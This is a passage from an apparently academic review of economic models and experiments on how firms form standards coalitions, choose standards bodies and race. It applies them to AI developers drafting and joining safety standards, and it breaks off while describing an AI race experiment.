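(*n* + 1)*a* − *Q*,

where *Q* is the sum of the squared sizes of all the associations. The first part reflects the firm's own lower costs, and the second reflects the lower costs of everyone in the market. The score only ranks profits, so a negative one doesn't mean a loss.

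If ten firms all join one association, each scores 11 × 10 − 100 = 10. Suppose instead that one firm decides how many others to invite, and those left out then form their own association. This order of moves follows Bloch's 1996 paper, *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*. The inviting firm does best by forming an association of eight. Each member then scores 11 × 8 − (64 + 4) = 20, while the two excluded firms each score −46.

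The two excluded firms would like to join. If one of them could, its score would rise from −46 to 17, and the last firm would then raise its own score from −71 to 10 by joining too. The original members' scores would fall from 20 to 17 and then to 10. The same firms with the same costs can thus form a closed association of eight or an open association of ten, depending on who controls admission.

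Open admission doesn't always bring everyone in when firms differ. In one of Belleflamme's examples, four firms reduce their unit costs by 1, 3, 5 and 6 respectively for each member of their association. The firm that benefits least stays out because joining would help its three competitors too much. If the second firm's figure is 2 instead of 3, no arrangement is stable, because some firm always wants to move. In landscape theory, by contrast, switching always stops. Belleflamme also considers firms that disagree about which of two associations suits them better. A stable arrangement then exists, and if both associations form, every member of an association likes that association more than any non-member does.

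Economides and Skrzypacz (2003), in *Standards Coalitions Formation and Market Structure in Network Industries*, apply similar reasoning to compatibility standards. Customers value a standard more when more firms use it, but firms that share a standard sell more similar products and so compete more fiercely. A firm's profit rises with

*V* = *αs* − (1 − *α*)*H*,

where *s* is the share of all firms that belong to its camp and *H* is the sum of the squared shares of all the camps. Here *α* measures how strongly customers value a widely used standard, compared with the effect of competition, and is unrelated to the *α* in landscape theory. One divided by *H* is the effective number of camps, calculated in the same way as the effective number of proposals. With 13 identical firms that invite one another in turn, the results are as follows.

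| *α* | Sizes of camps | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 camps of one | 13 |
| 0.2 | six of two, one of one | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 7, 5, 1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 10, 3 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 11, 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 1 |

At an *α* of 0.62, 12 firms form one camp and leave the last one out. Each member of the camp scores 0.246, only slightly more than the 0.240 it would score if all 13 were together, while the excluded firm does far worse, at −0.278.

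Economides and Skrzypacz show that camps of equal size arise only when every firm stands alone. If there are exactly two camps, the smaller must have fewer members than half the larger plus one. Thirteen firms could split nine to four, but not eight to five or seven to six. In the UNIX model, by contrast, camps can be evenly matched, as in the second stable arrangement of the four developers, which has two camps, each with a combined size of 7.

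Much of this depends on the assumption that sharing a standard makes products more alike. That may not be true of safety standards, since two AI models that pass the same test can remain as different as before. If there were no extra competition inside a camp, *α* would be 1 and everyone would belong to a single camp. Developers would then need another motive to exclude competitors, such as keeping a valuable safety certificate scarce or withholding shared test software.

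It would also require the power to refuse members. Economides and Flyer (1997), in *Compatibility and Market Structure for Network Goods*, consider coalitions that own their standards and can therefore veto newcomers. A private consortium could do the same through its charter. A committee under ANSI's rules has to let any interested party join, so it could exclude firms only by subtler means, such as high participation costs.

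### Standards that cost rivals more

A firm can also gain from a standard that its competitors have to follow. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The firm needn't lose money first, as it would if it sold below cost to drive a rival out. The strategy can be profitable even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs produces less, which lets the dominant firm raise its price or market share.

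Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that take its price as given. The dominant firm profits if the standard raises the price it can charge for its original output by more than it raises its own average cost. If the standard doesn't change what customers will pay, this condition is

Δ*A* < Δ*M* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *σ*)*f*)).

Δ*A* is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and Δ*M* is the increase in its rivals' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is *σ*. When the price rises by 1%, sales fall by *e*% (the elasticity of demand) and the rivals' supply rises by *f*%.

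Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, *e* is 0.5, *f* is 1 and the standard raises the rivals' marginal cost by 9. The right-hand side is then 9/2.25, or 4, so the firm gains from the standard if its own average cost rises by less than 4. A rise of 6 fails this test, even though it is smaller than the rivals' rise of 9. If customers are more sensitive to price and *e* is 2, the limit falls to 1.5. It also falls to 1.5 if *e* is still 0.5 but the firm has 90% of the market, because its rivals then supply so little that raising their costs affects the price less.

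Testing a model before release costs about the same whether a thousand or a hundred million people go on to use it. It therefore raises a developer's average cost but barely changes its marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. Such testing wouldn't raise the market price in the way the formula describes, but it could still drive a small developer out or deter a new one. A $10 million test programme equals 1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $1 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $50 million. Salop and Scheffman also recognise that a large enough increase in average cost can make some small firms leave and others stay away.

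They also describe when a standard can raise a whole industry's profits. If barriers keep new firms out, customers are insensitive to price, and compliance raises marginal costs by more than average costs, the price can rise by more than the average cost of compliance. Established firms might then all support an expensive standard because customers would pay for it. Unanimous industry backing is therefore poor evidence that a standard serves the public.

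A self-interested motive also does not prove that a standard is harmful. Salop and Scheffman note that customers can be better off even at a higher price if the change that raises the price also makes them value the product more. A safety standard might do that, and it might also protect people who never buy the product.

### Telling the explanations apart

These accounts lead to different expectations about the number and size of camps, and about how firms outside a camp behave.

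| Account | Expected camps | Most informative observation |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape theory | Two by assumption, sometimes evenly matched | Close competitors take opposite sides even when the drafts are similar |
| Free-riding | One or more small groups, with many firms outside | Outsiders decline to join but welcome the members' compliance |
| Exclusive associations | One large camp and one or more smaller ones | Outsiders apply and the members refuse them |
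| Raising rivals' costs | A camp behind a costly rule, opposed by those it would hurt most | The sponsor resists cheaper methods that would be just as safe |

The size of a group is hard to interpret without knowing what its rules cost members. In the free-riding example, each firm gets 0.3 from its own compliance, so if the standard cost 0.25 instead of 1, firms would comply without an agreement. A body that includes nearly every developer may have overcome free-riding, or it may have written down what its members were already doing. Comparing members' practices before and after they joined would help show which happened.

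A sponsor's motive is also unclear when it campaigns to make a standard compulsory. A sponsor trying to burden its rivals needs a law or pressure from customers, because they would ignore a voluntary standard. But firms that comply out of concern for safety have reason to want the same law. In the ten-firm example, making everyone comply would raise the payoff of the original four from 0.2 to 2. A better test is how the sponsor responds to a proposal that would make compliance cheaper for small developers without weakening the protection, such as free test software or shared evaluators. The sponsor should accept the proposal if it wants the safety benefit and object if it wants to burden its rivals. The same test could help assess the charge that AI safety standards protect incumbents.

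A developer can also have mixed motives. It might join a body because it shares the members' concern about accidents, help keep a close competitor out, and then support a rule that it can meet more cheaply than others can. Records of applications, refusals and amendments would help show which of these motives mattered most.

### Models of AI races

Most game-theoretic work on competition between AI developers concerns a later decision, whether to take precautions while racing to develop the technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that each choose how much to invest in safety, knowing that cutting precautions improves their chance of finishing first. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, when they have better information about how capable each team is. The result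 about information should interest anyone drafting a standard on disclosure, although the model does not include the drafting of standards.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to modelling the decision to join. Developers can act independently or enter a binding agreement to act safely, with penalties for breaking it. In the model, these agreements lead to better results for society than punishing all risky behaviour, because some risk-taking is worthwhile. The model still treats the meaning of "safely" as settled, so no developer has to write the requirements or argue for a version that suits it.

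Modelling the decisions to draft, join and comply together can change the answer. In the earlier example, four of ten firms comply. If writing the standard lowered a firm's payoff by 0.5, a firm that expected to be one of the four wouldn't write it alone, because it would gain only 0.2 from the agreement, even though the industry as a whole would gain 8. The four could solve this by sharing the work, which would lower each firm's payoff by 0.125. Otherwise the most likely author is a firm that expects to stay outside the agreement, because it would gain 1.2 from the others' compliance. The four would then have to trust a draft from a developer that didn't intend to follow it.

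## Models of committee rules and the choice of forum

A standards body's rules affect who chooses to propose a standard. If rival sponsors have to hold out until one gives up, a competing draft may not be worth writing, whereas a quick way of settling disputes can lead to more drafts. A sponsor that dislikes one body's rules may also be able to take its draft to another.

### Committees and markets

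*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) models three ways for firms to settle on a compatibility standard. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, a firm commits itself without negotiating and hopes the others will follow. In a mixture of the two, firms negotiate but any of them may commit first. In the model, the committee is more likely than the market to produce a common standard. The committee is slower, but it does better than the market even after allowing for the value of speed, and the mixture does better than either.

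Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe the committee in this model as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until one gives way. They describe the market as a game of "grab the dollar", in which a player who grabs alone wins but both lose if they grab at the same time.

A simplified example, not Farrell and Saloner's own, gives the same ranking. Each of two sponsors gets 12 if its own standard wins, 10 if the rival's wins and nothing if they end up with incompatible standards. They act once a quarter and discount the future at 10% a year. In the committee, each insists or gives way, and they agree if exactly one gives way. In the market, each launches its standard or waits. If only one launches, the other follows. In the mixture, the sponsors may launch in any quarter in which their meeting fails. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each chooses at random,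 with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

| Procedure | Average wait | Chance of incompatible standards | Value to each sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 4.4 months | 13% | 9.24 |
| Committee | 12.6 months | 0% | 9.97 |
| Mixture | 3.8 months | 6.5% | 9.98 |

The market does worst because a sponsor willing to accept the rival's standard has to wait until the rival launches it, whereas in a committee it can accept it immediately. The mixture lets a sponsor end a deadlock by launching, and its meetings settle some disputes before both sponsors launch, but with these numbers it does only very slightly better than the committee. Farrell and Simcoe see similar reasoning in the motto of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), "rough consensus and running code", which encourages firms to start building before they have settled every issue.

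Safety standards can coexist, so their sponsors may lose less when both launch. If each sponsor then gets 9 instead of nothing, the market produces two standards 54% of the time, usually at the first opportunity. If each gets more than 10, neither has any reason to follow the other, and both launch. Developers that can publish safety standards on their own are therefore likely to produce several.

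### How long rivals hold out

A short calculation shows how long two sponsors in a committee can expect to wait. Let *a* be the value of winning, *b* the value of losing and *r* the annual discount rate. Suppose each sponsor gives way at a constant rate *h*, so that its chance of giving way in a short time *dt* is *h* *dt*.

A sponsor that holds out for that short time delays the *b* it could have had immediately, which costs it *rb* *dt*. It also has a chance *h* *dt* of gaining *a* − *b* because the rival gives way. It is indifferent between the two options when

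*rb* = *h*(*a* − *b*), so *h* = *rb* / (*a* − *b*).

Either sponsor can end the contest, so it ends at a rate of 2*h*. The expected delay is one divided by that rate:

(*a* − *b*) / (2*rb*).

With *b* = 10 and *r* = 0.1, the expected delay is one year if *a* is 12 and three years if *a* is 16. Individual waits vary widely. When the average is three years, 37% of contests would last longer than ISO's normal 36-month limit.

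Each sponsor expects only *b*, because giving way at once is as good as anything else it can do. With *a* at 12 and *b* at 10, the two together expect 20, although an immediate agreement would give them 22. The delay cancels the whole advantage of winning. Greater impatience doesn't reduce this loss, because doubling *r* halves the wait but doubles the loss from each month of it. Tossing a coin at the start would give each sponsor an expected 11. This agrees with Farrell and Saloner's result for evenly matched sponsors, as summarised in Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009).

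Safety standards may take longer to agree on because complying with them is expensive. Suppose compliance costs each sponsor 8 whichever draft wins, so the payoff from winning, *a*, falls from 12 to 4 and the payoff from losing, *b*, falls from 10 to 2. The advantage of winning is still 2, but the expected delay rises from one year to five because the loser now has much less to gain from an agreement. If *b* falls to zero or below, a sponsor has no reason to give way.

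In practice, standards often take years to develop. The IEC reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991, according to Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 paper. Bargaining is only one cause of delay, but the paper cites evidence from the IETF that links conflicting interests to slower decisions. If bargaining causes most of the delay, more meetings are unlikely to help much.

### When a second draft is worth writing

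The waiting game implies that once one organisation has submitted a draft, any drafting cost, however small, should deter a second from writing a rival. This result is derived here and not taken from Farrell and Saloner. Suppose the second organisation can write its own draft at a cost of *c*. If it backs the existing draft, it gets *b* immediately. If it writes a rival, it enters the waiting game, where its expected payoff is *b*, so it expects *b* − *c* overall.

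This deterrent works only if the second organisation knows about the first draft. When *a* is 12 and *c* is 1, there is an 84% chance that both will draft if they decide at the same time, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Public notice of new projects, which ANSI requires of the organisations it accredits, could therefore prevent many duplicates.

Yet organisations do write rival drafts even when they know a draft already exists, possibly because they know more about the quality of their own drafts than others do. In Farrell and Simcoe's model of consensus, each sponsor knows its own draft's quality but not its rival's. The winner's payoff is the winning draft's quality multiplied by *W*, and the loser's is the same quality multiplied by a smaller number, *L*. A sponsor with a better draft holds out longer because it has more to gain from winning. When the sponsors are otherwise alike and follow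 the same strategy, the better draft wins.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, *W* is 12 and *L* is 10. A second organisation that stays out expects 10, because the first draft has an average quality of 1. Writing a draft of average quality would add about 3 to this before drafting costs, while a draft of quality 0.5 would add about 0.75. With a drafting cost of 1, the average draft would therefore be worth writing but the weaker one would not. This assumes that the first sponsor infers nothing from the second's decision to enter. If it recognised that only sponsors with fairly good drafts enter, it might give way sooner.

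The second sponsor might also win concessions. In Farrell and Simcoe's example, negotiators of the V.42 modem standard broke a deadlock by including both protocols. If two sponsors with payoffs of 12 and 10 can quickly merge their drafts into one worth 11 to each, the second gains 1 by entering, so it will enter if its draft costs less than that. It might even write a draft that it never expects to win. Farrell and Simcoe raise the same concern about cash payments between sponsors, which could encourage firms to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them.

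Unequal patience can also make entry worthwhile again. The waiting game has equilibria in which one sponsor never gives way and the other gives way at once. If everyone expects the second sponsor to outlast the first, the second can get 12 without waiting, and will enter if its draft costs less than 2. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM in computing and AT&T in American telecommunications may once have been the firms others expected to prevail. They also note that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, which would favour large firms' drafts. An AI developer that urgently needs a recognised standard to sell its product would be in a similarly weak position.

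### Breaking deadlocks without inviting more drafts

Choosing a draft at random avoids the wait but makes submitting one more attractive. With two drafts, the second sponsor has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is (*a* − *b*)/2 before drafting costs. If *a* is 16, *b* is 10 and drafting costs 1, a fifth draft would still be worth submitting and a sixth would just break even. Farrell and Simcoe similarly warn that a formal rule of random choice could encourage low-quality proposals.

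They suggest letting a neutral participant break the deadlock after the sponsors have had some time to hold out. This participant doesn't need to know which draft is better. The longer both sponsors hold out, the more likely it is that both drafts are good, so there is less to gain from waiting to find out which is better.

In the example with quality spread from 0 to 2 and *r* at 0.1, the best time to intervene is after about 1.4 years, when the sponsors will have settled 92% of contests themselves. If *W* rises to 16, the best time hardly changes, but 30% of contests are still unresolved and need a coin toss. Sponsors that expect intervention at this time have no reason to concede earlier or later. ANSI's balance rules could bring suitable tie-breakers onto a committee, though users and other members may have interests of their own.

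Ending the contest sooner also gives sponsors more reason to improve their drafts. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a sponsor benefits from improving its draft only if it wins, and a long wait reduces that benefit. The incentive is strongest for a sponsor chosen in advance, but its rivals then have no reason to draft anything. If a coin toss settles the contest immediately, each sponsor has half that incentive. The incentive is weaker still when sponsors try to outwait each other, and improving a draft that eventually loses can do harm because its sponsor holds out longer.

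### Compromise before submission

In these models, the content of the drafts is fixed before the sponsors meet. In *The Politics of Compromise*, Bonatti and Rantakari (2016) let each member of an organisation choose what to propose and how hard to work on it. Members who work harder tend to finish their proposals sooner. Once at least one proposal is ready, the members decide what to adopt.

A sponsor that needs its rival's agreement has a reason to moderate its draft. Suppose two developers prefer stringency levels of 0.3 and 0.7, and each values a standard at 1 minus its distance from the preferred level. The stricter developer finishes its draft first. The other developer could reject that draft and write a counterproposal, which would be worth 0.75 to it after allowing for cost and delay. A standard at 0.55 is also worth 0.75 to it, so it will accept any draft up to that level. The stricter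 developer therefore proposes 0.55 instead of 0.7.

An impartial referee could remove that restraint. In this example, the two developers' payoffs add up to 1.6 for any standard between 0.3 and 0.7. A referee concerned with their total payoff would adopt a finished draft at 0.7 rather than wait for another, so the sponsor would not need to compromise. An earlier version of Bonatti and Rantakari's paper, from 2014, found that members choose extreme projects when an impartial third party makes the decision. Farrell and Simcoe's neutral tie-breaker looks better partly because sponsors in their model can't rewrite their drafts in response.

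However, compromise gives the stricter developer less reason to finish quickly, because it gets 0.85 from a standard at 0.55, compared with 1 from its preferred standard. In their 2014 version, Bonatti and Rantakari found that a consensus requirement can strike the right balance between compromise and effort, but not always. They found that deadlines for counterproposals also helped.

The 2016 version found that choosing whichever finished proposal is best for the group makes proposals too extreme. Rules that favour later proposals do better. In the example, such a rule might raise the value of refusing from 0.75 to 0.85, which would lower the strictest acceptable draft to 0.45. The best rule favours later proposals more strongly as the cost of effort and impatience increase, perhaps because the threat of a counterproposal would otherwise be weak.

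Even when a committee receives only one draft, there may have been a serious disagreement that the sponsor settled before submitting the draft. Comparing the draft with the sponsor's earlier policies or internal standards might show how much the sponsor conceded.

### Choosing a friendly but credible body

Sponsors that can choose among several bodies may have to compromise less. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how a sponsor chooses a certifier to persuade potential users that its idea is worth adopting. A friendly certifier is more likely to approve the idea, but users have less reason to trust its approval.

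Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a compact version of the model. A standard is worth *k* + *x* + *g* to users, where *k* is the part of its value that everyone can see, *x* is quality that only the standards body discovers, and *g* is what the sponsor concedes to users. In their setting, a concession might be free use of a patent. For an AI safety standard, it might be independent audits or stricter tests. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit, *π*. A body that gives the sponsor's profit a weight of *w* approves the standard when

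*k* + *x* + *g* + *wπ* ≥ 0.

Users can't see *x*, but they know how friendly the body is. They adopt an approved standard only if the average standard the body would approve on those terms is worth having.

Suppose *x* is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the sponsor's profit is 10 − *g*²/2. A sponsor whose draft looks weak, with *k* = −8, is choosing among three bodies. The table shows the best it can do at each.

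| Body's weight on sponsor's profit | Concession | Chance of approval | Sponsor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 51% | 2.6 |

The sponsor does best with the intermediate body. The strictest body rejects too many drafts, and although the friendliest approves more, users trust it so little that the sponsor has to concede more to persuade them. If the draft looked stronger, with *k* = −1.5, the sponsor would prefer the friendliest body and concede only 1, with a 95% chance of approval. Lerner and Tirole find more generally that sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier bodies and concede less.

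Forum shopping spreads proposals across several bodies when sponsors can choose where to submit, as AI developers now can, and their drafts differ in how convincing they look. It also weakens the deterrent in the waiting game, because a second sponsor can seek approval elsewhere instead of holding out against the first. If four equally supported drafts go to four different bodies, each body receives one proposal, although the effective number of proposals across the field is four.

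The need for compatibility limits this scattering, but it can also make the contest more destructive. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe argue that separate forums work well when users want variety and can easily convert between standards. When users need a single standard, separate forums may only harden positions, as when the rival Blu-ray and HD DVD camps each set up a body to promote their own video disc. Sponsors of safety standards face less pressure to return to a single forum, unless a regulator recognises only one body's standards.

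A large company can also afford to belong to many standards bodies. Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 paper cites an estimate that a medium or large corporate user of technology spends $50,000 a year on each body it belongs to, and reports that Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 in 2003. Smaller developers may have to choose a forum before they know which one would suit their draft.

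### Testing the model on standards bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on 59 standards bodies, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors out of four, giving one point each for being a special interest group, admitting only companies, deciding by majority vote and having been founded after 1995. They compared this score with an index of the concessions the body demanded, based on its patent-licensing rules and whether it required binding dispute resolution.

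Friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions, as the model predicts. The correlation between the friendliness and concession scores was −0.53. In an ordered logit regression, a method for ranked outcomes with no fixed distance between ranks, the coefficient on friendliness was −1.13 for the 55 bodies with enough data. Each additional point of friendliness thus cut the odds of a higher concession score to about a third. After controls for the type of technology, the coefficient was −1.36, which cut the odds to about a quarter. Both coefficients were significant at the 1% level.

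The model also implies that this pattern should be weaker where sponsors have few bodies to choose from, because a friendly body may then need to demand large concessions to make its approval credible. Chiao and colleagues reported a stronger relationship in fields with many bodies, but the difference was small (a coefficient of −1.55, compared with −1.32 in other fields), and each group had fewer than 30 bodies.

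Their test of whether better standards go to friendlier bodies is less convincing. They used the maturity of a technical field as a proxy for how attractive its standards were. Bodies in mature fields had an average friendliness score of 1.7, compared with 1.1 elsewhere, a difference that narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. However, the 2006 version of the paper reports a regression coefficient of −1.00 for maturity, which points in the opposite direction from both the averages and the researchers' interpretation.

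The sample was also limited to surviving bodies that the researchers found through existing lists and referrals. Few of these bodies made the strongest demands. Only 9% required free patent licences, and 9% had a dispute-resolution mechanism. The two scores might also be correlated for reasons unrelated to forum shopping. For example, an old body with many academic members could favour both consensus and generous licensing because of its traditions.

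Most importantly, the data cover bodies' rules but not how sponsors chose among those bodies. Friendliness and concessions tend to vary as the model predicts, but this doesn't show that any sponsor chose a body for the reason the model gives. A direct test would follow individual drafts and record which bodies their sponsors considered, where they submitted first and whether they went elsewhere after a rejection. For safety standards, it would also have to measure how strict each body's requirements were, since patent terms reveal little about that.

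## Laboratory experiments on entry and joining

Outsiders cannot easily measure what a company expects to gain from getting its own draft standard adopted. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets that gain, the cost of entry and the number of players, and pays participants accordingly. The experimenter can then compare their choices with the game's equilibrium.

### Waiting for a volunteer

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran the game with groups of different sizes. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. Larger groups also ended up with no volunteer less often, although the equilibrium predicts the opposite.

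They explain the result with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually pick the option that pays better but sometimes pick the other. The more a mistake would reduce their payoff, the less often they make it. In a large group, a few people volunteer even though they would earn more by not volunteering, and the group needs only one volunteer.

In the earlier example, where the burden of drafting is a quarter of what each developer gains, the chance of no draft without mistakes is 18% with five developers, 21% with ten and 23% with 20. Now suppose developers make mistakes. Each is equally likely to draft or abstain when both leave it equally well off, and its odds of drafting rise about 2.7-fold for every tenth of the benefit by which drafting leaves it better off. The chance of no draft would then be 12% with five developers, 9% with ten and 6% with 20.

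Goeree and colleagues also found that some people volunteered much more readily than others. If developers differ in the same way, the number of developers may matter less than whether one of them habitually writes the first draft.

The evidence on cost is mixed. In *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), an experiment with groups of three to about 100 people who played only once, a higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. Those groups are the better guide here because there are few frontier developers. Volunteering also did not decline steadily as group size increased.

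### Candidates who should have stayed out

In *The Citizen Candidate Model*, Cadigan (2005) reports an early test of candidate entry with a high and a low cost of running. At the high cost, the only equilibrium had a single candidate at the median. The low cost added an equilibrium in which two candidates with different positions ran. More people ran when the net benefit of winning was larger, as the model predicts.

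*Citizen Candidates in a Lab* (Elbittar, Gomberg and Trujano-Ochoa, 2021) measured how far entry exceeds the prediction. In the main treatments, 229 students in Mexico City took part in up to 30 elections each, in groups of three that changed each election. The three received positions of 20, 30 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each decided whether to run. A computer then cast 101 votes, one from each whole number on the scale, for the nearest candidate.

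Candidates paid either 5 or 20 pesos to run, and the winner received 25. Everyone lost a tenth of a peso for each point between their own position and the winner's. If nobody ran, each person lost 40 pesos. The entry rates and average numbers of candidates below are calculated from the counts that Elbittar and colleagues report.

| Voting rule | Cost | Ran from 20 | Ran from 30 | Ran from 80 | Average candidates | Equilibrium |
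|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5 | 47% | 87% | 87% | 2.2 | 30 alone, or 20 and 80 |
| Plurality | 20 | 23% | 87% | 57% | 1.7 | 30 alone |
| Runoff | 5 | 39% | 97% | 43% | 1.8 | 30 alone |
| Runoff | 20 | 23% | 96% | 23% | 1.4 | 30 alone |

Raising the cost of running and using a runoff each kept many outlying candidates away, but more than one candidate ran on average in every treatment where only one was predicted to. Running too often was expensive for the students, who started with 140 pesos, about $13 at the time. Under plurality voting, 38 of 58 students lost all of it at the high cost, while none of the 57 did at the low cost.

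A student at 20 could also end up worse off by running. If only the students at 30 and 80 ran, the one at 30 won with about 55 votes. A run by the student at 20 drew about 25 votes, nearly all from the student at 30, and the student at 80 won. The student at 20 then lost the 5-peso fee, plus another 5 pesos because the winner was further away. Where the draft with the most votes wins, a developer runs the same risk if it submits a draft only slightly different from one it could accept. ISO and IEC ballots avoid this because members vote on one proposal at a time.

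However, running was sometimes profitable for candidates who were predicted to stay out. In another treatment the positions were 30, 50 and 80, and only the candidate at 50 was predicted to run. In the sessions that began with these positions, students at 30 ran 88% of the time. They would have lost a two-way race against the candidate at 50, but students at 80 ran in 47% of the elections, and the candidate at 30 won three-way races. Given how often the others ran, running from 30 was worth several pesos on average. So if one sponsor enters by mistake, it can make sense for a second to enter too.

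When the far candidate stood at 70 instead of 80, so that the two outer positions were equally far from the centre, the far candidate ran 90% of the time and the centre candidate only about half the time. These positions have two equilibria. The one in which only the outer candidates run fits the results better, even though the centre candidate never runs in it. There were also two equilibria with positions of 20, 30 and 80 at the low cost, but the centre candidate usually ran. Elbittar and colleagues could not explain why the groups settled on different equilibria, and the theory does not explain it either.

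Everyone in these experiments knew the others' positions, but developers may have to guess how strict a standard their rivals want. Großer and Palfrey (2019) kept positions private and found that people with extreme views ran more often than moderates, and that fewer people ran as groups grew and running became more expensive. These results all matched their equilibrium predictions. When party labels revealed which side of the centre a candidate was on, fewer people ran and the candidates were more extreme, but the group still did better because it spent less on running and voters knew more.

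Candidates may also run to help others, and safety standards could attract sponsors with the same motive. In an experiment with 320 participants at two American universities, Cassar, Pate and Rigdon (2026) found that more people ran when the winner could redistribute earnings to the lowest earner than in an ordinary election. A purely commercial account of entry may therefore predict too few sponsors for a draft standard that would protect people outside the industry.

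### Misjudging the competition

A candidate's chances in an election depend on its position, but in many contests the chances depend on skill, which people judge badly. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) studied whether this misjudgment leads too many people to enter a market. According to Collins's *Overconfidence*, people who had chosen to enter a contest of skill seemed to forget that their competitors had also chosen to enter and also thought themselves skilled. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect.

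The error can be large. Suppose a developer's drafting team is better than 80% of the teams in the industry, and the best of five drafts wins. Against four teams picked at random, it would win 41% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself four times). But if only the best 40% of teams ever submit drafts, it is better than just half of its rivals and would win 6% of the time. If drafting cost a quarter of the value of winning, the developer would enter if it relied on the 41% estimate but not if it used the 6% one.

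Grieco and Hogarth offer an alternative to overconfidence as an explanation. They argue that people like uncertain gambles when the uncertainty concerns something they feel competent at, even if they don't overrate themselves, and their experiment supported this. Which explanation is right affects how to reduce duplicate drafts. A list of the other teams already at work should deter a sponsor that has forgotten about them, but may do little to deter one that enjoys the contest.

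Collins describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered when the task looked easy and too few when it looked hard. A page of safety principles looks much easier to write than a reliable test for dangerous capabilities. If the result carries over to safety standards, developers would produce too many statements of principle and too few test methods.

### Refusing to carry free-riders

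The free-riding models predict that just enough firms will join an agreement to make it worthwhile, and that the others will stay outside and benefit. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested a version of this prediction with 164 people at the University of Amsterdam. Of these, 88 could form an organisation, and the others played control games without that option.

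Each player in a group of four received 20 points a round and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every point in the pool gave every player 0.4 points in one treatment and 0.65 in the other. Keeping the points was always better for the individual, although all four did better if everybody contributed.

Before contributing, each player said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. Those who were willing then learned how many they were and voted on whether to activate it. A single "no" stopped it. If they activated it, the members shared a cost of 2 points, and the outsiders could contribute any amount. The same four people played 20 rounds.

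The payoffs below are for cases where outsiders contribute nothing. If there is no organisation and no one contributes, each player earns 20.

| Return per point | Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15.0 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | none outside |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | none outside |

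An organisation needs at least three members to be worthwhile for them at the lower return, and at least two at the higher return. If players care only about their own points, the stricter version of the theory predicts organisations of exactly these minimum sizes, as in the earlier free-riding example.

In practice, about three-quarters of the organisations that formed included all four players. Groups formed an organisation in 43% of rounds when the return was lower and 61% when it was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the final rounds, 70% to 100% of groups had one.

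Players often voted down smaller organisations, even though they would have earned more as members than with no organisation. At the lower return, a three-member organisation would have gained each member 3.3 points and the outsider 24. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of earning less than others. In the model they use, a fairly mild dislike is enough to make a player reject this organisation. At the higher return, the dislike would have to be about five times as strong, because the player would give up much more by refusing.

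Refusing can also be a bargaining tactic. The same four people met 20 times, so a player who blocked a three-member organisation in one round might get the fourth player to join later. As with the ten firms in the free-riding example, a threat to reject any organisation smaller than the full group could keep everyone in. That threat is hard to believe if players care only about points, but believable if they also dislike unfairness.

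The success of these groups seems to depend on their size. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) repeated the test with groups of four, eight and 12, and found that organisations almost never formed in the larger groups. Fewer people were willing to be bound, and those who were willing struggled to reach unanimity. Size alone makes unanimity much harder. If each member independently votes "yes" 90% of the time, a group of four agrees in 66% of votes and a group of 12 in only 28%.

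A safety pact among four leading developers might therefore include all of them or fail because one stays out. A pact among 12 would be unlikely to succeed unless it replaced unanimous consent with a weaker rule, such as ISO's two-thirds vote.

### Human and machine players in an AI race

Two recent experiments concern AI companies directly, but both study the choice between safe and unsafe development. Participants do not propose standards or join a standards body in either experiment.

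In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online to play companies in a race. In every round, safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Each company earned 1 if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

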